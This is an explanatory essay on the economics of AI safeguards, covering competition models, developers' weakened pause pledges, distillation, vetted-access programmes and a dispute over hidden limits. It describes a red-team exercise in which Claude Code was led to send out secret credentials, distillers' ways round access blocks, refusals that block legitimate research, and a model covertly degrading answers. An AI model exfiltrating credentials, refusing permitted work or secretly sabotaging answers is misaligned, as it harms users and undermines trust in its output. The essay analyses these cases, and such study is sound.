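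A careful reader could still approve 97% of requests, because most commands are harmless. The dangerous command planted in Anthropic's study is a better test of attention, and most testers missed it. This suggests that developers shouldn't rely on what people say about how careful they are. It doesn't show that Salerno and colleagues' respondents misjudged themselves, because the testers were different people.

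Yan observed both what people said they wanted and what those same people did. In the experiment, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group had to approve or deny every action. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

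Those who set rules chose "ask" 114 of 140 times, which suggests they wanted to decide case by case. When the agent asked about actions beyond the task, they approved 133 of 199.

| Action beyond the task | Approved by those asked about every action | Approved by those whose own rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
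| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |

Overall, the people who set rules blocked about 40% of these actions, compared with 60% for those asked about everything, yet they felt no less in control. Some of the approvals were surely sensible, since a call to confirm a flight is harmless and often useful. The money and messages weren't real, and the third column leaves out the people who had chosen "never", who were presumably the most cautious. Even so, people who ask to be consulted about an action evidently don't always block it.

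In these experiments the main risk was to the user. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested cases where the risk is to others. They gave 480 Americans a question to ask a chatbot and an innocent or malicious motive for asking it. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes to put in a light-hearted book, or to adapt into something offensive. Participants preferred a full answer whatever their motive. When the chatbot refused, those with a malicious motive reacted more negatively than those with an innocent one.

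The participants were role-playing, and the requests were mild. But if the result holds more widely, developers can't use satisfaction ratings to identify mistaken refusals, because people dislike justified refusals at least as much.

Zheng and colleagues also found that partial answers, which give general information but no usable details, reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. A developer that used partial answers might therefore lose fewer customers for the same protection. However, these answers didn't reveal that anything was missing, so an honest user might not realise that they needed to look elsewhere.

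### Should users decide for themselves?

Some respondents in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's data wanted to judge for themselves what is offensive, and many of those with mixed feelings about guardrails wanted to be able to override them after a warning. One respondent said that a book with detailed information about suicide methods had reduced their suicidal thoughts. The same person had been frustrated when a model refused to help them practise coming out to a transphobic parent. A developer that writes one rule for millions of people will get cases like these wrong, and the user often knows better than the developer in such cases.

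The case for letting users relax safeguards is strongest when they bear the risk themselves. A programmer who turns off permission prompts in an isolated environment, with backups, may be making a good decision. Many practitioners seem to think this way. Of those Salerno and colleagues asked about permissions, 82.2% were more willing to grant them in a controlled environment, and 76.6% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A developer worried about bad publicity might impose more protection than such users need.

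Even then, the decision may not really be the user's own. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code innocent-looking instructions that included sending secret credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, a check on the user's intentions would have found nothing unusual. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment, such as blocking the outgoing connection, would reliably have prevented the theft. Those credentials may also give access to systems that hold other people's data.

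A user's consent isn't enough when the risk falls on strangers who haven't consented. The 100 malicious users in the earlier example would choose to go without the safeguard. But users' complaints still matter. If the safeguard cost each user $10 a year instead of $2, the total would be $100 million, twice what it is worth to society, and users would be right to want it removed, even after accounting for strangers' safety.

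Friction also varies between users. Suppose the $2 average comes from 1% of users, perhaps biologists and security workers, each losing $200 a year while everyone else loses nothing. Checking the identity and purpose of those 100,000 people at $20 each would cost $2 million and could save them up to $20 million. They would regain most of the freedom to decide, as long as few of the 100 attackers passed as biologists.

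## How competition changes the decision

Competition raises *C*, the developer's cost of a safeguard, because dissatisfied customers, such as a biologist who keeps running into a filter, can switch to a rival's comparable model. It can also lower *d*, the amount by which the safeguard reduces the chance of harm, because an attacker blocked by one model can try another.

### Two firms

Suppose two developers, Firm A and Firm B, each choose to be careful or hasty. A careful developer tests its model and adds safeguards before release. The invented numbers below show each firm's profit, with Firm A's first.

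| | Firm B is careful | Firm B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A is careful** | 10, 10 | 3, 14 |
| **Firm A is hasty** | 14, 3 | 6, 6 |

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each choose whether to use safeguards. If B uses them, A earns 10 by using them too but 14 by skipping them, because it reaches the market first and wins the customers whom B's filters annoy. If B skips them, A earns 3 by using them and 6 by skipping them. A therefore earns more by skipping safeguards whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both skip them and earn 6, although each would have earned 10 if both had used them. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to use safeguards doesn't solve it, because each firm would still earn 4 more by breaking its promise if the other kept its own.

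The table leaves out harm to strangers, so the firms have a selfish reason to want a way out of the dilemma. But the dilemma depends on the payoffs in the table. If a hasty firm facing a careful one earned 9 instead of 14, perhaps because large customers distrusted it, each firm would do best by matching its rival's choice. Both might then be careful or both hasty, depending on what each expected the other to do.

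Outsiders don't know what real developers would earn in each case, so economists make assumptions about the market and calculate when rushing is profitable. Three models from 2026 produce different results.

### Racing to be first

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its system causes a catastrophe. An earlier summary of the model, *Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026), adds that luck partly determines when each firm finishes. The winner takes a prize if its system causes no catastrophe, and every firm suffers a large loss if it does.

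When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts a larger share of those resources into speed and a smaller share into safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. This happens even though a firm in a crowded race has less to gain from hurrying. The firm also has less to lose from neglecting safety, because its own carelessness matters only if it wins.

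Suppose a firm speeds up by 10%, which makes a catastrophe one percentage point more likely if its system wins. Against one equal rival, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52.4%, and the overall risk of catastrophe rises by about half a percentage point. Against nine equal rivals, its chance of winning rises from 10% to 10.9%, and the overall risk rises by about a tenth of a point. With nine rivals instead of one, the firm gains a little over a third as much from speeding up but adds about a fifth as much risk.

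When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race to build AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. Suppose the prize is 100, a catastrophe would cost every firm 1,000, and the risk of one is 10%. Winning is then worth 90 − 100 = −10. A firm with a one in five chance of winning expects 18 − 100 = −82. If it dropped out and the others carried on at the same risk, it would expect −100, so it stays in. In an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda offers this as an explanation of why the heads of some AI companies warn publicly about the technology's dangers while investing billions in building it.

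Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if there are fewer firms than the critical number, because firms with something to gain from a good outcome put enough of the extra resources into safety. Above that number, it makes AGI more dangerous.

In the race model, a firm also has a reason for restraint, because if it can convincingly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A safer competitor makes losing the race less dangerous, which plausibly weakens the urge to win whatever the risk. In the two-firm table, a firm's caution doesn't slow its rival, because the rival does better by rushing whatever the firm does.

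Rivals will respond only to restraint that they can see and believe. Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, find that in their model a race can continue forever if firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped. If detection is fast enough, every equilibrium ends the race in finite time. But fast detection also makes it more attractive for each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

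### Releasing early, or letting a rival go first

Choi and colleagues extend their two-period model of release and testing to two developers. A firm that releases before its rival keeps a larger share of the market. The paper gives several reasons for this. Users' prompts and corrections help the developer improve its model, a good model helps its programmers build the next one, and customers who have organised their work around one system find it costly to switch. Because developers build their models in similar ways, the two systems are likely to be safe or unsafe together.

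Suppose two firms are each deciding whether to release an AI system now or wait until the second period. Releasing now would cost a firm 1 on average, because the damages it might have to pay outweigh one period's profit. There is a 70% chance that both systems are safe and a 30% chance that neither is, and a reliable test would show which by the second period. The market for safe systems will be worth 20 in that period. The firms will share it equally unless one released first, in which case that firm gets 15.

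- If both wait, each expects 7.
- If one releases early, it expects 9.5 and the other 3.5.
- If both release early, each expects 6.

The first-mover advantage alone creates another prisoner's dilemma. Each firm does better by releasing early, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither released early.

Firms are more tempted to go first when their systems are more alike. Going first helps only if both systems turn out to be safe, because a firm gets the market anyway if its rival has to withdraw an unsafe system. If the two risks were independent, both systems would be safe only 49% of the time, and the expected gain in market share from going first would be 2.45 instead of 3.5.

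But similarity can also make firms wait, because each can learn whether its own system is safe by watching the other's release. Suppose that no test works, that going first brings no advantage, and that a firm releasing early loses 8 on average. If its system proves safe, both firms can sell in the second period, which is worth 7 to each on average. The firm that releases first therefore averages −1, while the firm that waits averages 7, so neither releases, although they would have gained 6 in total if one had.

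Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, judged by the firms' joint profit. But when a catastrophe would greatly harm society, they find that it is best for society if both firms hold back in the first period, as long as the second period doesn't count for too much more than the first. In that case, firms that wait for each other may benefit everyone else.

For a given first-mover advantage, the outcome depends on how likely the systems are to be unsafe. At lower risks, competition makes firms release too early. At higher risks they wait for each other, and at very high risks they would hold back even without competition. Sometimes two outcomes are stable, one where both firms release early and one where both wait, as in the two-firm table with 9 in place of 14. Fear of missing out can then lead both firms to release early when they could both have waited.

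### When competition pays for safety

Tsoy also examines competition among the businesses that buy a developer's model, such as the travel agencies with chatbots. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from other agencies.

Tsoy's formulas show how strong this motive can be. Suppose two agencies offer fairly similar services (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), and each has unit costs of half the most that any customer would pay. If preventing accidents cuts one agency's unit costs by a tenth, its profit rises by 36% and its rival's falls by 13%. The agency would therefore spend up to 36% of its former profit on the improvement, although the two agencies' combined gain is only 23% of that profit. In this model, competition generally makes agencies spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit.

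The developer that supplies the model may still spend too little, because it still negotiates a separate fee with each agency.

The models disagree because they cover different kinds of competition and harm.

| Model | What firms compete for | Who bears the harm | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Being first to build AGI | Every firm, and society | More speed and less safety |
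| Choi and colleagues | Market share from an early release | The developer in part, society for the rest | Release too early, or each firm waits for the other |
| Tsoy | Customers of businesses that use AI | The business that uses the model | More safety spending by those businesses |

Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks, assumes that more safety training never makes an AI model less useful, and gives no advantage to a business that releases first. An agency in Tsoy's model has no reason to cut corners, because it would bear the consequences itself. In the AGI race, by contrast, safety uses up resources that would otherwise have sped up development.

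Together, the models suggest that competition will strengthen safeguards that protect the buyer and weaken those that mainly protect other people, especially if they delay a release. Auto mode in Claude Code is an example of the first kind, since customers like it and it speeds up their work. A promise to stop training a model until it is safe is among the safeguards most likely to be weakened.

### What developers promise if rivals don't

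Several developers have made such a promise in a safety framework, a published set of rules on which safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

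Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

An appendix to Anthropic's policy makes delay depend on the position of competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until it can match or exceed their protection. The policy does not commit Anthropic to delay when rivals are close and one of them is careless,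 which is the case in the two-firm table where the careful firm earns 3.

Other commitments don't depend on what rivals do. Anthropic still promises to keep filters against biological and chemical weapons that are at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It had given up its obligation to pause, but in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to do so whenever it thinks fit.

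In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause soon attracted criticism.

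These conditions prevent OpenAI from quietly relaxing its safeguards, but the condition on overall risk is easier to meet than it looks, because once a rival has released a dangerous model without safeguards, a second such model may add little to the danger. OpenAI would also decide whether the conditions are met. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, staff recommend safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

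A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) judged that Google DeepMind had also retreated, effectively voiding the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and saw similar backsliding at Meta. The reviewers also found that these developers share the principle that a company need not apply its rules strictly when competitors don't follow similar ones.

### How the frameworks score

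The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger control of AI, published the index in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas, mainly from public documents from before 3 June. Five of the companies also answered a survey. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 out of 4.3), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, both a C. The Chinese company DeepSeek, France's Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI failed. For their frameworks alone, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. According to the index, all four companies had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally.

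Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the reviewers are prominent advocates who share the institute's worries about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own controls. Both points justify caution about the grades, but the finding on pledges depends less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new texts. Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges do make some safeguards depend on what competitors do.

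The grades are a poor measure of the retreat. One reviewer thought Anthropic's change had undermined safety frameworks in general, yet Anthropic's overall grade was the same as in the previous edition, and its framework still received the highest mark.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) is a narrower study that scored only the frameworks, covering those of 12 companies. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

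Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores are partly natural for an industry with so little practice in managing risk. They also scored what companies had written down, which may differ from what the companies do. Still, the study found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why, and that several measured their own risk relative to competitors. If each company promises only to be no worse than the others, all of them can become less careful without breaking their promises.

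### Is one firm's restraint pointless?

Developers defend the changes by arguing that a single firm's restraint may achieve little. Anthropic argues in its new policy that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

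This argument is partly right for misuse. The safeguard in the main example costs $20 million and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%. Suppose two developers offer equally good models, and the chance falls to 0.5% only if both adopt the safeguard. If only one does, most attackers use the other model, and the chance falls only to 0.9%.

The first developer to adopt the safeguard then spends $20 million to give society $10 million of protection. If the second follows, it spends another $20 million and adds $40 million of protection. A developer is therefore right that its safeguard isn't worth the cost if its rival will never adopt one. But if both reason this way, society goes without $50 million of protection that would have cost $40 million.

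Safeguards may prevent little misuse if attackers can switch to a rival's model. This argument is weaker when the developer's model is much better than its rivals', because attackers who switch get a worse model. Anthropic's commitment to delay when it is in the lead reflects this. The argument mostly fails for accidents. A developer that keeps its own agents from breaking into other people's servers prevents those break-ins whatever its competitors do.

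Critics think developers were always going to use the conditions to escape their commitments. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* recounts their argument that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for billion-dollar training runs won't tolerate commitments that interfere with returns. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute add that conditional promises encourage a race to the bottom.

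The race model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues partly supports the critics, because a firm that gives up a commitment also loses its power to slow its rivals. But that power depends on the rivals believing the commitment. Anthropic could always revise its policy, so its old promise to pause may never have been firm enough to influence anyone.

In mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. According to the index, all of this support is conditional on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together under terms each can verify. A developer caught in a prisoner's dilemma would make this offer, but so could one that did not want to pause and expected others to refuse.

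### Did competition cause the retreat?

Anthropic said it dropped its pause commitment because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, in a statement quoted by Firstpost. The timing seems to support this explanation, since four leading developers loosened their promises while competing closely. But a company has an obvious reason to blame its rivals for an unpopular decision. Anthropic also concedes in its policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen".

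Anthropic might have dropped its commitment to pause even without competitors, since a pause would have delayed its revenue. Such a promise costs a developer nothing while its models are far from dangerous, but becomes expensive to keep as they get close. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It dropped the commitment two weeks later.

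Law may also have had an effect. As Stelling and colleagues note, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Legal requirements also explain some additions unrelated to rivals, such as the second framework OpenAI (2026) published in May to show how its practices meet new rules in California and the European Union.

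Some revisions also improve a framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reviews the 2025 version, which contains the clause on rivals. It calls this version clearly better than the old one, partly because it gives more attention to models that misbehave inside the company, but still finds it underspecified and "totally inadequate". In its own policy, Anthropic gives a technical reason for change: fixed lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid.

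The commitments Anthropic kept and dropped are better evidence of competitive pressure than the dates. It kept its weapons filters, which it had already built and which need little computing, and dropped its unconditional promise to stop, which could have made it fall behind competitors. The models predict this pattern, but a company that just dropped its most burdensome commitment would produce it too. The dispute over data retention is clearer evidence, because Anthropic warned beforehand that the rule could hurt its business if competitors didn't adopt it too.

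In August 2026, OpenAI slowed down without waiting for other developers to do the same. After the Hugging Face incident and early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, it paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the stricter security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that chief executive Sam Altman called it "a good time to slow down".

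OpenAI's pause is evidence against the idea that competition makes restraint impossible. OpenAI faced strong rivals in August, and its framework contained a clause that might have excused it. Instead, it rated Astra as critical under that framework in September and required stronger safeguards for it. But the pause followed an incident that had already harmed another company, so OpenAI had its own reputation and security to protect. The pause was also short, at least for the models closest to release.

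By December, OpenAI was describing the pause as a competitive burden. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company proposed common thresholds, arguing that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind. A single developer can evidently hold back for a while, particularly after a scare, but OpenAI's pause doesn't show whether one could do so for a year against rivals that don't.

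### Copying each other's safeguards

Rivals can also raise one another's standards. Anthropic published a safety framework in 2023, and other developers soon had their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* initially compared three frameworks and found the same main parts in each, including tests for dangerous abilities, conditions for halting development, and plans for outside or board oversight. By late 2025, 12 companies had published frameworks, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025).

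Many companies published their safety frameworks after a 2024 international summit on AI in Seoul, where governments had asked for such commitments, so imitation doesn't fully explain why the frameworks spread. The early frameworks also influenced legislation, an effect that a developer considering only its rivals would miss. GovAI notes that they served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so a voluntary promise by a few firms helped to create obligations for others.

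Technical safeguards also spread between companies. In August 2026, OpenAI described a monitor with the same basic structure as the probe-first filter that Anthropic had published in January. OpenAI may have copied the idea or developed it independently, since both companies had the same reason to save computing power. It is also unclear whether one company copied the other's automatic checks on coding agents.

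Anthropic's policy promises a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if Anthropic has strong evidence that it reduces the main risks significantly more than its own, and if Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost. The company won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime. The promise therefore does more to encourage safeguards that are cheap to add than those that take time.

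A developer can benefit from copying a safeguard it would never have invented. In the main example, the developer valued a $20 million safeguard at only $5 million a year and left it out. If a competitor published a design that cut the yearly cost to $4 million, the developer would adopt it. The competitor would gain too, because a safeguard that every developer uses no longer causes customers to switch developers.

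Even so, companies have not copied many of each other's best practices. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Best practices combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Treating risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
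| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |

The gap is largest in governance, where companies could adopt established practices from other industries without any scientific advance. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, although Anthropic already had such an executive. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since an executive and a few auditors cost very little compared with training a model. But a risk officer with real authority could delay a release, and managers are probably least willing to accept that when a competitor is about to launch.

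## How the business model decides which safeguards pay

Developers with the same competitors can make different decisions about the same safeguard because they earn money in different ways. The private co-benefit *B* tends to be largest for a developer that sells access to a model it keeps secret, because others could steal or copy what it sells. It is much smaller for a developer that publishes its model's weights (the trained parameters). If a company attracts users by allowing what its rivals refuse, a safeguard may remove part of what it sells.

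### Hosted models and the fear of copying

A developer can charge for a hosted model only while customers can't get something similar for less. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Developers often use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but competitors can use it to make a cheaper substitute. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

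That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a usage cap per account would probably not have stopped the campaign. To find such a campaign, a developer has to connect accounts that share payment details, timing or wording. Catching a hacker who spreads an attack over several accounts requires much the same records and software.

OpenAI made a similar complaint to a US House committee, according to Just Security, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on the distillation of American models by Chinese developers. It names six Chinese companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies describe companies that buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams, send requests through grey-market proxies,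 and switch automatically to another route when a developer blocks one.

The companies accusing Chinese developers of copying their models are competitors, and the government making the same accusation is a rival. Outsiders can't easily judge how much of the Chinese models' quality comes from copying. But a developer that believes it is losing business to copying has a commercial reason to find out who its users are.

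Some of these accounts also cost developers money directly. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Hacker News, mentions stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys, the codes that let software use a model. A developer that accepts a stolen card may have to refund the payment after supplying the computing.

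Losses to copyists and fraudsters can decide whether monitoring pays. In the main example, a developer would adopt the $20 million safeguard only if it brought more than $15 million a year in private benefits. A developer making $5 billion a year in profit from its models would reach that figure if the safeguard kept copyists and fraudsters from taking just over 0.3% of that profit.

Safeguards against copying a model protect the public only where they also work against criminals. Identity checks, stored records and software that links accounts are useful for both purposes. But a monitor built to find thousands of accounts asking similar questions may miss a single account whose owner is planning an attack. A developer that follows its commercial interest will therefore pay for the safeguards that serve both purposes and spend less on detecting signs that a user is building a weapon.

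Anthropic accepts some inconvenience to customers to prevent others from copying its models. When it launched Fable 5.1, it stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the transcript of Claude's thinking, the working notes the model produces before it answers. Distillers, who train their own models on Claude's output, had used this well-known trick to extract the notes. The change will reach existing accounts with later models, and a few customers will then have to adapt their software.

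Developers will probably stop short of protecting their models completely from copying. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, suspects that a reasoning model tends to reveal its working notes and that fully preventing this would make it much less intelligent. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert concludes that developers would have to weaken their own economic position to protect their models completely. This is a guess from outside, but if it is right, developers will tolerate some copying because stopping all of it would drive away paying customers.

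### Selling restricted abilities to vetted customers

Vetted access lets a developer sell approved customers some of the capabilities that its filters withhold from others. Anthropic began with Project Glasswing, giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations where a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

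At first, organisations could not simply apply for access to Anthropic's Mythos models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes two months in which they lobbied the company for it. Since October, security teams have been able to apply through the Cyber Verification Program. Glasswing's members move into the program's most permissive tier, Specialized Access.

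Anthropic considers what an organisation does, whether it can confirm the organisation's identity, and whether somebody could divert the model's abilities or force the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Some of these organisations would presumably pay well, so this caution probably loses Anthropic sales.

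Biologists had to wait longer. Anthropic promised them a programme when it launched Fable 5 in June, but in August it was still limiting biology and chemistry researchers to its less capable Opus models. By then it had enrolled the first participants in what became the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it runs with the US government. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic now invites life scientists to apply.

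OpenAI's equivalent for security work is Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak. It has two tiers, Blue and Red.

| Programme | Who can join | What approval unlocks | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Organisations that do security work; individuals, for the defensive tier only | Fewer blocks on security tasks, with Mythos as well as weaker models | Work for outside customers needs separate approval |
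| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Vetted life scientists | Mythos with filters designed for professional research | Filters on other subjects, such as hacking, stay on |
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Organisations, governments and adult individuals | Fewer refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol | Standard filters on GPT-6.2 Astra; internal use only |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Approved businesses | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber | GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval; internal use only |

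An individual who wants Daybreak Blue needs a paid plan and a physical security key, according to OpenAI. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that OpenAI checks a government ID. Without the key, a criminal who can't pass the checks might get in with a password stolen from someone who has.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how approval changes what users can get from its models. OpenAI asked for a working attack on a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered to write a scanner for vulnerable versions instead. With trusted access, the same model wrote the attack and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but refused to run the attack against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group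 for work such as authorised break-in tests, accepted that request as well.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that even an updated version scored only 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, compared with 81.8% for the ordinary model. Customers who went through the vetting were therefore mostly applying for permission to do work that the ordinary model would refuse.

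Vetting customers brings in revenue for a developer that would otherwise restrict its model, but loses money for one that would otherwise sell the unfiltered model to everybody. Suppose 1,000 organisations would each bring in $100,000 a year in profit if a model could help with their security work, and vetting costs $5,000 for each. A developer that would otherwise block all of them gains $95 million a year by vetting them. A developer that would otherwise sell to everybody loses $5 million, plus its profit from anyone who fails the checks or refuses them.

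Anthropic did not charge vetted customers extra for fewer filters, and Mythos 5 cost them less than half as much as Mythos Preview had. OpenAI states that a contract or purchase does not guarantee approval. Neither company seems to grant exemptions based on who pays the most. Both still profit when approved customers use their models, and both were considering selling shares to the public, according to Axios.

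Developers can also sell the results of a dangerous ability without giving anyone direct access to it. Since August, Claude Security, a product that looks for flaws in a company's code, has let customers run its scans on Mythos 5. They get a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but they can't ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this carries much less risk than direct access. Customers pay the usual price for the computing their scans use. Anthropic also set up a $35 million fund of free credits for securing open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers who could not have paid.

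Under this arrangement, Anthropic decides who gets the model while competing with some of the applicants. In October, according to its terms, it was not yet reviewing applications from companies that wanted to build Mythos-class security products for their own customers, although it had said in August that it was working with selected partners on such tools. Its own scanner was already on sale. Anthropic has a good safety reason to start with a product whose interface it controls. But a strict general filter also gives security companies a reason to seek Anthropic's approval, so Anthropic would have a commercial reason to keep the filter strict even if the danger had passed.

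### The hidden limits on AI research

Suspicion of this kind turned into a public dispute within hours of Fable 5's release on 9 June. The dispute was over the filter on requests about developing advanced AI, such as building the systems that train large models or designing specialised chips. Anthropic had described the filter in the model's system card, a 319-page document of test results and safety information.

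Anthropic openly switched users to a weaker model when they asked Fable 5 about hacking or biology. Fable 5 kept answering questions about AI development, but Anthropic made those answers worse without telling the user. The system card, which Interconnects quotes at length, lists three ways Anthropic could do this: altering the user's prompt, pushing the model's internal activations in a chosen direction as it wrote, or applying a small amount of extra training.

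Anthropic justified the limits on safety grounds, saying it worried about speeding up other developers whose systems might be as dangerous as its own but have weaker safeguards. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, and it argued that a technical limit would hold back the customers most willing to break them. It hid the limits to save time, since a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust.

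*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. That figure understates the harm. A visible refusal wastes perhaps 50 cents' worth of a user's time, but an engineer who gets a deliberately poor answer may spend a day looking for the mistake in their own work. If that day is worth $500, one hidden intervention does as much damage as 1,000 visible refusals. Because users couldn't tell whether the limits had affected them, anyone working on AI also had a reason to distrust every weak answer.

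Hiding the limits also removed a check on mistakes. Biologists could complain when Fable 5 blocked a harmless question, and their complaints helped get the filter changed. Users can't report an intervention they never learn of, so Anthropic's customers had no way to test its claim that the hidden version produced very few false positives.

The critics included people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Lambert called the limits "market entrenchment tactics" and asked why the company had not used an open filter, as it had for other subjects. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype used to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

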